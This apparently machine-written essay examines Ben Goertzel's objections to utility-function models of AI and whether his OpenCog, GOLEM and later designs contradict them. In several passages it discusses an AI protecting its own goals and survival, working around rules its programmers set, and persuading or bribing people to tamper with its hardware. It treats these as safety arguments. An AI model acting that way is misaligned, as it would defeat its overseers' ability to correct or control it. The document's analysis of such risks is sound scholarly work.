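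*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a fast loop that keeps an agent's current goal within a stable region, and a slower loop that revises the region when the agent keeps crossing its boundary. Persistent trouble would then count as a sign that the goal needs to change. This would help in the case of the owner who can't smile, because the dog would fail day after day. But a user who pressed an agent to lie every day would also cause persistent trouble, so the slower loop's revisions would need to depend on the reasons for a change as well as how long the pressure had lasted.

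Another reader pointed out that repairing one value can damage another. If the dog restores its habit of guarding the house by barking at every visitor, it may please its owner less. With limited computing power, a system with several values might never return to its original balance, even if each value passed the deletion test on its own.

### What Goertzel's team has tried

OmegaClaw agents already modify their own code. Goertzel told Shapira that an agent occasionally changed itself so that it no longer worked, or misunderstood what a user wanted and did something else. The team responded by having agents try changes on a clone first. That should reveal a change that breaks the agent immediately, but a slow change in its goals could easily go unnoticed in a short trial. In the same interview, Goertzel said that OmegaClaw didn't yet have a sophisticated goal system, and that he expected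 to add one by the end of the summer.

In his July post, he says that the mathematical theory is done and that experiments "will be done soon". The first experiment could be quite small, with one agent and one monitored value. The longer paper behind the post includes instructions for building this in Hyperon.

In a follow-up about the week after the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel described a much larger set of planned tests for groups of OmegaClaw agents. Some would start different versions of an agent from the same snapshot, give them the same experiences and compare what they learned and forgot. Others would use deliberately bad agents to check that the scoring detected them. In one environment, called SelfLab, a simple fixed program would control which self-modifications were allowed, and the learning parts of the system could not override it. So Goertzel was still willing to put fixed restrictions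 on self-modification in systems below the human level.

The team was also gradually moving control of the agents from the language model to the AtomSpace, where programmers can inspect and monitor values more easily. The follow-up reports no deletion tests, and as of December 2026 no measurement of regenerative depth appears to be public.

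## What did the builders object to in utility-function models?

Goertzel objected to the idea that an advanced AI would maximize a fixed utility function. In 2010 he mainly doubted that anyone could prove such a system safe. By 2015 he thought utility functions were a poor description of any real mind, and in 2026 he complained that most AI systems' goals don't really belong to them. Most of his objections were replies to Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The other builders said very little on the subject.

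### The case for a fixed utility function

Omohundro's 2008 paper on the "basic AI drives" appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, which Goertzel co-edited. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would tend to become a consistent utility maximizer, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose a dog prefers chicken to kibble, kibble to a biscuit, and a biscuit to chicken, and will do a trick for any swap it likes. It trades its chicken for a biscuit, the biscuit for kibble, and the kibble for chicken. After three tricks, it has the chicken it started with. A system that noticed such a cycle in its own preferences, and could rewrite itself, would have a reason to fix them.

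It would also have a reason to protect them afterward. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists "utility function preservation", self-protection and self-improvement among the goals that this literature expects advanced AI to develop.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the argument more general. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some things, such as surviving and gaining resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, warned that people might be unable to stop a self-improving AI from achieving its goals, which could be disastrous if those goals differed from ours.

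Yudkowsky was more concerned with what would make an AI safe. He held that human values are complex and fragile, so a description of them that leaves something out can lead to a terrible result. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent smiles. Waser (2008), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, summarized Yudkowsky's 2004 position as requiring "an explicit and inalterable top-level goal". That goal was to fulfill humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and talked it through together. Waser doubted that anyone could find a coherent set of goals for such a diverse species, but thought working societies showed some common ground.

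Omohundro's argument makes Yudkowsky's more urgent, because an AI that protects its goals will also protect its programmers' mistakes. Becoming consistent could even introduce new mistakes. The dog can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each choice gives a different ranking. Its original preferences don't determine which ranking it will protect.

### The 2010 dispute was mostly about proof

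In October 2010 Goertzel published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", a blog post that IEET, a technology-ethics institute, also carried. The "Scary Idea" was that building an AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Supporters of the Singularity Institute had repeatedly made this claim in comments on one of Goertzel's earlier posts, and some told him they hoped OpenCog would fail.

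Goertzel said he had never seen the argument set out clearly, so he reconstructed it in four steps:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level may improve itself too quickly for people to stop it.
4. Unless the design is provably friendly, this rapid improvement will probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

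He found the first step reasonably plausible but was much less convinced by the others. He also thought the first step was largely irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind, as he had told the institute's Anna Salamon earlier that year. OpenCog's builders meant to choose its goals and raise it among people.

In the post, Goertzel objected to utility functions only indirectly. A safety proof needs a mathematically precise goal, but he described human values as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting". He thought people understood these values largely through empathy, experience and practical know-how, and that an AGI would learn them best by spending time with people. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable, which would make a proof even harder. His own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but he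 considered it far too wasteful to build.

Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, because they had changed over the centuries and would continue to change. But everyone who changed them had a human brain and a human upbringing, so this history is little evidence of whether an approximate copy of those values would hold up in a very different kind of mind.

### Minds that only partly follow their goals

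Goertzel's first book, in 1993, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Between January and May 2012, in a written dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, he said that this view still guided his practical work but that he thought it missed something.

In March 2012 Goertzel suggested that it might be impossible to build a highly intelligent system driven strictly by explicit goals. Working out how to serve an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real system would have to rely partly on processes that need less computation and don't consult its goals. Those processes might gradually lead it away from some goals and toward others. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the institute had none for the opposite view.

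Goertzel (2015) was more definite three years later in *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name. He wrote that human goals "shift constantly over time, and have only limited influence" on behavior. He accepted that some utility function could be made to fit anything a finite system does, but compared this to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to keep the Earth at the center of their models. This is a fair criticism of utility functions as a description of people, but Omohundro's argument was about systems that, unlike people, can rewrite themselves.

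Goertzel accepted that goals might describe an AI better than they describe a person, and called OpenCog "far more goal-driven than any human being". But he thought its formal goals would guide a real OpenCog system without fully determining what it did, because other activity would also affect its behavior and could help redefine the goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar objection, calling it a fallacy to assume that one rigid goal could determine every decision of a mind flexible enough to deal with people, other AIs, animals and the weather. This objection seems too strong. A chess program has a fixed definition of winning and can still find moves that its programmers never imagined, so a fixed goal doesn't require fixed methods. The paper's point about large language models is more convincing. These models absorb their values from an enormous number of human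 texts, and it's hard to see how those values could reduce to one function that scores every possible answer.

### Growing out of a goal

Goertzel also argued in 2015 that an AGI that always maximized its original goals could never develop the way a child does, by becoming interested in fundamentally different things as well as getting better at the old ones. He expected a superintelligent AGI to leave its explicit goals behind, much as builders take down scaffolding.

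Goertzel took some of this from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, whose theory of "open-ended intelligence" describes intelligence as a process of self-organization with no goal given in advance. Weinbaum told him that competence and goals develop together and "cannot seriously be decoupled".

Muehlhauser had already asked in 2012 why an intelligent system would decide that its own final goal was stupid and change it. The example under discussion was an AI whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser pointed out that if intelligence means being good at achieving goals, pursuing this one is not unintelligent.

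Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals. This doesn't answer Muehlhauser, who doubted that the system would want to revise its goal. Goertzel's view that top-level goals change through spontaneous activity, without the system deciding to change them, is a better answer, because the system might then lose a goal it wanted to keep.

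But Yudkowsky also worried about this kind of drift. In the 2015 essay, Goertzel listed what he took to be the core beliefs of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He agreed that an AGI with human-friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them if it could modify itself freely, and partly agreed that its new goals would have little to do with human values. He disagreed mainly with the last belief, that this would quite likely end the human race. The two sides were therefore closer on whether goals would last than on how much harm would follow if they didn't.

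A fixed goal also leaves more room for growth than Goertzel acknowledged. Suppose a dog's permanent goal is to do whatever its owner would want if she knew all the facts. It can learn that she has come to hate barking, and stop. Coherent extrapolated volition is a goal of this type, since the AI's idea of what people want can change while its commitment to them stays the same. But the dog could never stop caring about its owner. Goertzel wanted an AGI to be free to develop in ways its makers couldn't foresee, which would include losing that kind of commitment, and Yudkowsky wanted to rule such changes out.

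### Would an AI that kept its goals lose to one that didn't?

In 2012 Goertzel accepted that Omohundro's drives would probably appear if many separate AIs were competing for resources. He doubted that the future would look like that, because AIs might partly merge into a network of minds. Muehlhauser replied that the argument didn't depend on competition, because any system that plans to achieve its goals will find resources and survival useful.

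By 2015 Goertzel had withdrawn the concession. He now thought competition might favor AIs that didn't care about preserving their utility functions, because such AIs would be free to build the most powerful successors they could think of.

The size of this advantage depends on how hard it is to check a successor's goals. Suppose two AIs each consider 1,000 designs whose abilities follow a bell curve. One AI chooses the most capable design. The other can confirm that a random 100 of the designs share its goal, and it chooses the most capable of those. On average, the first AI's choice will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical design, and the second's about 2.5. If the second AI could check all 1,000 designs and they all shared its goal, its choice would be as good on average as the first's, since a successor can have the same goal and differ in every other way.

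The AI with the more powerful successor has also given up something it wanted. If that successor doesn't share its goal, winning may not advance the goal, so an AI that plans ahead has a reason not to compete this way. Goertzel's argument is about which AIs would win, and Omohundro's is about what each AI would choose, so both could be right.

### What limited computing power changes

The resource objection came up early in the 2012 dialogue, in a disagreement about probability. Muehlhauser wanted an AI to approximate ideal probabilistic reasoning and decision theory as closely as possible. The usual proofs that this is the correct way to reason rely on consistency assumptions, such as that two ways of reaching the same conclusion must give the same estimate. If the dog's memory gives a 50% chance of chicken and its internal simulation gives 40%, the dog needs processing time to reconcile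 them. Goertzel said that only a mind with unlimited computing power could always do so.

Muehlhauser answered that the ideal was still worth approximating, and that science succeeded because it came closer to the ideal than earlier methods did. Goertzel replied that no theorem shows that approximating the ideal is the best strategy for a mind with very limited resources.

The same objection weakens Omohundro's argument but doesn't defeat it. Suppose the dog's circular preferences waste 3 units of effort a month, and finding and fixing them would take 600. The repair would take 200 months to save as much effort as it used, so a sensible dog might leave its preferences alone. A more capable system could probably find the problem with less effort, and would waste more by ignoring it if its decisions were larger. Limited resources are a good reason to expect an AI to fall short of perfect consistency,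 but they don't show that it would stay far from consistent as it improved.

Some researchers measure an agent's intelligence by how well it optimizes many utility functions, giving more weight to the simpler ones. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), Goertzel and Monroe objected that which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. They suggested that much of real intelligence might consist of finding the right language, and that optimizing afterward was only "mathematical crunching".

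### A goal that somebody could swap

By 2026 Goertzel was saying that the goals of most current AI systems were "bolted on", unlike the self-repairing goals he wanted to build. A programmer could change the reward function of a reinforcement-learning system without changing its neural architecture.

This objection is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's dislike of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If programmers can give the same architecture almost any reward, then the thesis looks roughly right for current systems. Goertzel's view makes more sense as a claim about future minds whose goals have become part of how they think. In 2012 he called this view the "interdependency thesis", meaning that in practice certain levels of intelligence tend to go with certain goals. He granted then that the orthogonality thesis might be true in principle, but asked why anyone should care. In his 2026 debate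 with Shapira, he called it "a very dishonest and misleading idea".

He was less certain what values a superintelligence would end up with. He told Shapira that it might well converge on compassion even if it "starts off kind of nasty", but that he had not yet convinced himself of this. In July 2026 he also complained that Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments concerned agents nobody had built, with properties nobody could measure. The same objection applies to the interdependency thesis, at least where it concerns superintelligence.

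### Neither side examined OpenCog's goal system closely

Goertzel told Shapira that Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Webmind urging the team to stop their work. The commenters in 2010 wanted OpenCog to stop too. As Goertzel reported it, neither criticism depended on how the system's goals worked. The critics thought any AGI without a proof of safety was too dangerous, so details like promises of payment would not have changed their minds.

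In the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser accepted GOLEM as a genuine safety idea but didn't discuss OpenCog's top-level goals or its attention economy. One of his general points still applies to designs like OpenCog. He argued that a superhuman AI would find ways around any rules its programmers had placed outside its utility function, because the rules would get in the way of its goals. Goertzel made a very similar case against unchangeable parts and guardrails in 2024.

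He also became more sympathetic to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for the goal itself, which he had dismissed as "incredibly infeasible" in the 2010 blog post. His 2024 paper, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, recommends guiding AGIs toward "reflective equilibrium", in which a mind keeps revising its values, goals and actions until they fit together. He thought AGIs doing this in close collaboration with many different human communities would come fairly close to Yudkowsky's idea. But he hadn't accepted the rest of Yudkowsky's program. In May 2024 he called provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept" in the title of a newsletter post.

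### Did the other builders agree?

Goertzel and Joel Pitt wrote in 2012 that they doubted friendliness could be guaranteed. But someone can doubt that a safety proof is possible and still think an advanced AI would maximize a utility function, as many of Goertzel's opponents feared it might.

Nil Geisweiller may have been more comfortable with utility functions than Goertzel was, since he had compared the design to a Gödel machine, which has an explicit utility function. Neither Geisweiller nor Cassio Pennachin, who co-wrote the 2014 book with him and Goertzel, seems to have published a separate objection to utility-function models.

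Eddie Monroe is the only other OpenCog author who clearly put his name to part of the criticism. But the 2017 paper that bears his name refers to "the author" in the singular and mostly summarizes Goertzel's earlier work, so it isn't strong evidence that Monroe reached the same view independently.

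## Did the designs contradict those objections?

The fixed version of GOLEM contradicts Goertzel's doubts about utility maximizers. CogPrime, the main design, mostly doesn't. However, when he argued that CogPrime would behave ethically, he gave its goals more control over it than he later thought people's goals had over them.

A design can have explicit goals without contradicting Goertzel. In 2015 he accepted that OpenCog was more goal-driven than any person, but he doubted that a real general intelligence, taken as a whole, would act to maximize one lasting function. A design contradicts him only if it would have to act that way to work as he said it would.

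### The case for a contradiction

In March 2012 Goertzel suggested that it might be impossible to build a highly intelligent system driven strictly by explicit goals. That October, in the CogPrime overview, he claimed that general intelligence could come from a system that "uses much of its resources seeking to achieve its goals".

The overview also explains the purpose of CogPrime's many kinds of memory and learning. They help the agent find the procedures with "the best probability of working toward its goals". When there is only one goal, which the agent either achieves or doesn't, this is the same as maximizing expected utility. Give success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. A procedure that succeeds with probability p then has an expected utility of:

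p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

In one of the overview's tests for a preschool robot, the robot can earn the same reward for an easy task or for one it only occasionally completes, and it should choose the easy one. In another, somebody new walks in while the robot is learning from its teacher, and the robot should control its curiosity and keep paying attention to the teacher. The dog that played on Monday and ate on Tuesday, depending on what it noticed first, might well fail the second test. Both tests suggest that the designers hoped a mature system would outgrow some of this inconsistency.

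Goertzel's claim about ethics is harder to reconcile with those objections. He thought a CogPrime system with commonsense human ethics as its goals could reliably behave more ethically than any person. He expected its motives to be "much more consistent and less conflicted and confused" than ours, because it would choose the actions that seemed most likely to achieve its goals. But in 2015 he wrote that human goals have only limited influence on what people do. If CogPrime's goals had equally little influence, ethical goals would not make it reliably ethical. If they had much more, a function built from those goals should predict its behavior fairly well.

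The overview's plan for self-improvement is also close to what Omohundro described. Goertzel imagined an advanced system designing its own algorithms by proving theorems about which ones "will best help it achieve its goals". Two years earlier he had called the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after such a proof, obviously infeasible. Unlike the Gödel machine, CogPrime could also improve itself without these proofs. One method is supercompilation, which replaces a procedure with a much faster one that does the same thing. A system that used it correctly would not change what its goals meant, unlike the dog that started checking only for the words "good dog". With either method, the system would get steadily better at pursuing its existing goals.

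GOLEM seems to contradict those objections, because it chooses its programs by their expected score on a goal. A critic could therefore say that Goertzel relied on goals whenever he argued that his systems would be intelligent or safe, and played them down whenever someone drew an alarming conclusion from them.

### How much control the ethics claim needs

A system can be reliable in one respect without maximizing anything. A dog, for example, can reliably avoid biting even if it has no consistent preference between chicken and playing fetch. Goertzel could therefore have expected ethical goals to rule out certain actions and leave the rest of the system's behavior fairly open.

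This defense needs a mechanism that lets ethical goals rule things out, but the overview describes a mechanism that funds goals by relevance. In its story of a robot building a car-man, the goal of gaining knowledge gets less money because it isn't immediately relevant to the teacher's request. If ethical goals worked the same way, they could have very little money whenever the system hadn't noticed that someone might get hurt. The overview doesn't mention an exception for them.

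Goertzel thought it infeasible to guarantee that an AGI would be ethical, much as he and Pitt had said about friendliness that February. He also acknowledged that no CogPrime system was advanced enough for meaningful experiments on its ethics. The ethics claim is therefore compatible with his doubts about utility functions, but the published goal economy gives little reason to believe it.

### Two goals with separate budgets

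The best defense of CogPrime is that it has no permanent rate for trading one goal off against another. Each goal has its own balance of internal currency, which can change for reasons unrelated to how good an outcome would be.

Suppose the dog can either bark for chicken (A) or fetch the ball (B). The goal of being fed has a budget of 50 for A, and the goal of pleasing the owner has a budget of 30 for B. Both actions always work and cost the same, so the dog chooses A because it has the larger budget.

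Suppose that before the dog acts, the goal of being fed spends 30 units on a long inference about whether there are treats in the cupboard. The inference produces nothing useful. The dog is still just as hungry and the chicken is still on the table, but the dog now chooses B.

| When the dog chooses | Budget for being fed | Budget for pleasing the owner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inference | 50 | 30 | A |
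| After the inference | 20 | 30 | B |

A utility function that ranks only A and B would need U(A) > U(B) to explain the first choice and U(B) > U(A) to explain the second. These can't both be true, so no fixed ranking of A and B explains the dog's choices.

A ranking does fit if the outcomes include the budgets. Let the utility of each option equal the budget behind it at the moment of choice:

| Outcome | Utility |
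|---|---|
| A, with budgets of 50 and 30 | 50 |
| B, with budgets of 50 and 30 | 30 |
| A, with budgets of 20 and 30 | 20 |
| B, with budgets of 20 and 30 | 30 |

The dog now chooses the option with the higher utility both times, and the same rule works for any other pair of budgets.

### What the second ranking predicts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to an agent with one consistent set of preferences, but it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. Someone who believes any consistent agent has a utility function can therefore say that the dog's preferences changed between the two choices, or that the dog cares about outcomes that include its budgets. Neither reply is a mistake, but the second makes the claim much weaker.

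Suppose the dog could face this choice with ten different pairs of budgets. It could choose A or B in each case, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of behavior. Ignoring ties, a fixed ranking of A and B fits only two of them, always A and always B. A function that can give a different number to every combination of action and budgets can fit all 1,024, so saying that the dog has some function of this kind doesn't rule out anything it might do.

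The rule "choose the option with the larger budget" is much more informative, because it fits only one of the 1,024 patterns. But the rule comes from knowing how the budgets work, and calling it a utility function doesn't improve the prediction.

The function in the table may also misdescribe what the dog wants. It gives chicken a value of 50 when the food budget is full and 20 when it is low, so an agent that wanted the highest value would try to keep the budget full, perhaps by avoiding long inferences about cupboards. But the dog's goals are to be fed and to please its owner, and neither concerns its own bookkeeping. We could remove the incentive to protect the budget by giving 1 to whatever the dog chooses in each situation and 0 to the alternative, but then the function would only list the dog's choices.

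The claim predicts more if outcomes are limited to things the agent plausibly cares about, such as food, play and the owner's mood. With that limit, the two-budget dog is a counterexample. Omohundro's argument needs a similar restriction, because an agent that protects its utility function behaves in a recognizable way only if the function is about something recognizable.

The dog's changing preference can cost it units. Before the inference, it would pay 1 unit to exchange a game of fetch for chicken, and afterward it would pay 1 unit to change back. If the bank refilled the budgets every evening, the dog could lose 2 units a day and still end up with the game it started with. A system that redesigned itself to serve its goals might notice the waste and adopt a permanent exchange rate. But it might keep the separate budgets, because they stop one goal from spending everything. The two-budget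 defense is therefore strongest for CogPrime as its programmers would first build it, and weaker for any version CogPrime might later make of itself.

### Activity without a goal, and goals that change

Goertzel considered both goal-directed and spontaneous activity important. He explained that the overview concentrated on the first "for simplicity's sake", so its emphasis on goals is partly a matter of presentation. Twelve years later, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* likewise described PRIMUS, the newer design for Hyperon, as driven partly by top-level goals and partly by other factors, including self-organization.

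But undirected activity is only good evidence against maximization if it affects what the system does. Background processes might invent thousands of concepts without direction from any goal, while the system still chooses every action according to its goals and serves them as well as its knowledge allows. A dog that keeps exploring the garden while another dog steals its dinner is a better example of a system that isn't maximizing, though even that exploration might serve a goal. Novamente's virtual dogs explored spontaneously, but novelty was one of the goals their programmers gave them.

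Changing goals support a different part of Goertzel's view. He expected a CogPrime system raised by compassionate people to develop its own variant of human ethics, which would keep evolving along with ours. Two copies raised in different schools could end up with different values, and neither would keep exactly the ones it started with. Such changes are a good reason to doubt that one fixed function would describe a system for its whole life. But the system could still maximize whatever function it had at each moment, so changing goals alone don't answer the charge.

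Target ranges help even less, because the distance between a need and its range can serve as a utility function whose best value is zero.

### Did Goertzel change his mind about GOLEM?

A fixed GOLEM is a utility maximizer by design, as far as its predictions and search allow. It could correct the two-budget dog. Suppose OpenCog supplies GOLEM's first Operating Program, which has separate budgets. The dog wastes time changing its mind, so it pleases its owner a little less often than it could, and the program's expected score is 0.78. A version with a permanent exchange rate has an expected score of 0.80. If the Searcher finds this version and the Predictor predicts its score correctly, the Metaprogram will adopt it. GOLEM would tend to remove the inconsistencies that made CogPrime hard to describe with a utility function, at least when they lowered the score.

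Goertzel's confidence that a self-modifying AI could preserve its goals rose and later fell. In the 2008 blog post *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, he wrote that he "certainly didn't answer the question" of how to prevent goal drift. By 2014, he was arguing in the journal article on GOLEM that the system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. In 2024, he rejected unchangeable parts for any system at or above the human level.

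Goertzel had changed his mind by 2024 about whether the conditions for GOLEM's success were realistic, but the 2024 paper doesn't show that the earlier argument was invalid. GOLEM was supposed to keep its goal if nobody interfered with the hardware, and Goertzel now thought that an advanced AI could persuade or bribe someone to interfere. He had already recognized in 2010 that human goals are vague and keep changing. His new objection that changeable parts will find ways around fixed ones is more direct, because GOLEM depended on choosing programs that wouldn't try to do this.

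The change is still substantial. GOLEM was meant to make AGI almost surely not destructive, while the 2024 paper offers only a strong bias toward good behavior, with no absolute guarantee. The change probably began well before 2024, since the paper cites Goertzel's publications from 2015 and 2016 for related arguments. But it was gradual, because in 2021 he still planned to implement GOLEM someday.

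Goertzel also kept part of the idea behind GOLEM. In the simplest 2024 version, the metagoal is meant to preserve itself, as GOLEM's goal is, but no fixed parts protect it. He thought this would work better if the metagoal were closely tied to the system's motives, its picture of itself and its general view of the world. This view is much easier to reconcile with the adaptive GOLEM, in which every part may change, than with the fixed one.

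### Is a CogPrime goal merely stored?

In 2026 Goertzel said that a system has a goal only if it would rebuild the goal after losing it. His examples of what might be deleted were a "goal atom" and a line in a prompt. He thought he "probably should have nailed down" much earlier what it means to have a goal.

An immature CogPrime system can't edit its list of top-level goals, so it can't remove one by deliberately changing itself. A top-level goal therefore comes close to stability, the middle grade in Goertzel's scheme, although its meaning can still drift.

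The same restriction makes it hard for the goal to pass the deletion test, in which, as Goertzel put it in 2026, the "grip" has to come back as well as the words. Goertzel thought CogPrime could rebuild a lost concept from its associations, with some effort and perhaps small changes. In a separate passage, he described an agent that partly forgets how to build the base of a tower and works it out again from what it knows about the middle. So if someone deleted "the owner is pleased" from the dog's AtomSpace, the dog might recover the idea of a pleased owner. But an immature system can't add a top-level goal, so the dog couldn't make that idea a top-level goal again.

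The deleted goal might return in a weaker form. Suppose 40 subgoals served the goal of pleasing the owner, and 10 of them also served the goal of being fed. Those 10 would still have funding after the deletion, so the dog might keep fetching the ball because an owner who enjoys the game gives it more food. It might even adopt pleasing the owner as a subgoal of getting food, but it would then have a reason to please her only while she controlled the food.

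A mature CogPrime system that could edit its top-level goals might pass the test. The 2014 book by Goertzel and colleagues has a section on explicit changes to the set of top-level goals, but the team had no developed science of how to manage them. So in the published design, an early CogPrime system stores its goals and keeps them fairly stable, but it doesn't possess them.

GOLEM does worse by this standard. The 2014 article presents it as a wrapper for many different AGI systems, so its goal sits in a separate component by design. Replacing that component, the Goal Evaluator, would give the system a new goal without any other change to its architecture. Goertzel made almost exactly this complaint about most AI systems in 2026, when he called their goals "bolted on".

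### A verdict for each design

| Design | Closest thing to a utility function | Does it contradict Goertzel's objections? |
|---|---|---|
| Novamente's PleasureNode (2002) | One pleasure level that the system tries to raise | It conflicts with his later views |
| CogPrime's goal economy | Promises of payment combined with feasibility | No, but the ethics claim needs more goal control than the design secures |
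| OpenPsi | Distance of each need from its target range | Not directly, but it is easier to describe as a maximizer than the goal economy |
| Fixed GOLEM | Expected score from the Goal Evaluator | Yes |
| Adaptive GOLEM | Expected score, by a standard that may change | No |
| The 2024 metagoals | None for outcomes, only limits on how goals change | No |
| The 2026 conversational agent | Weighted sum of an action's scores on each goal | Partly |

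The PleasureNode predates Goertzel's main objections to utility functions by about ten years, so it is better evidence of a change in his views than of two incompatible views held at once. He also intended it to be only part of what motivated the system, because he expected teachers and experience to shape what gave the system pleasure.

OpenPsi and the conversational agent are closer to utility maximizers than they first appear. Only a utility function that included its bookkeeping could explain why the two-budget dog switched from chicken to the ball. When a dog switches from food to play after a full meal, the function only has to include its hunger, which the dog is supposed to care about. The conversational agent's weights also depend largely on its needs, so one reasonably simple function might explain why it comforts a student at one moment and teaches at the next, though its fast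 judgments and shifting overgoals would make the fit imperfect.

Metagoals are compatible with Goertzel's objections even if they make a system's goals stable. A dog could keep the goals of being fed and pleasing its owner for the rest of its life without settling on an exchange rate between them. The 2024 paper also presents goal stability as something a creator, or the system itself, might want, without claiming that every intelligent system will seek it.

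It is too early to tell whether OmegaClaw contradicts the objections. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira in 2026, OmegaClaw's agents could already modify themselves but didn't yet have a sophisticated goal system.
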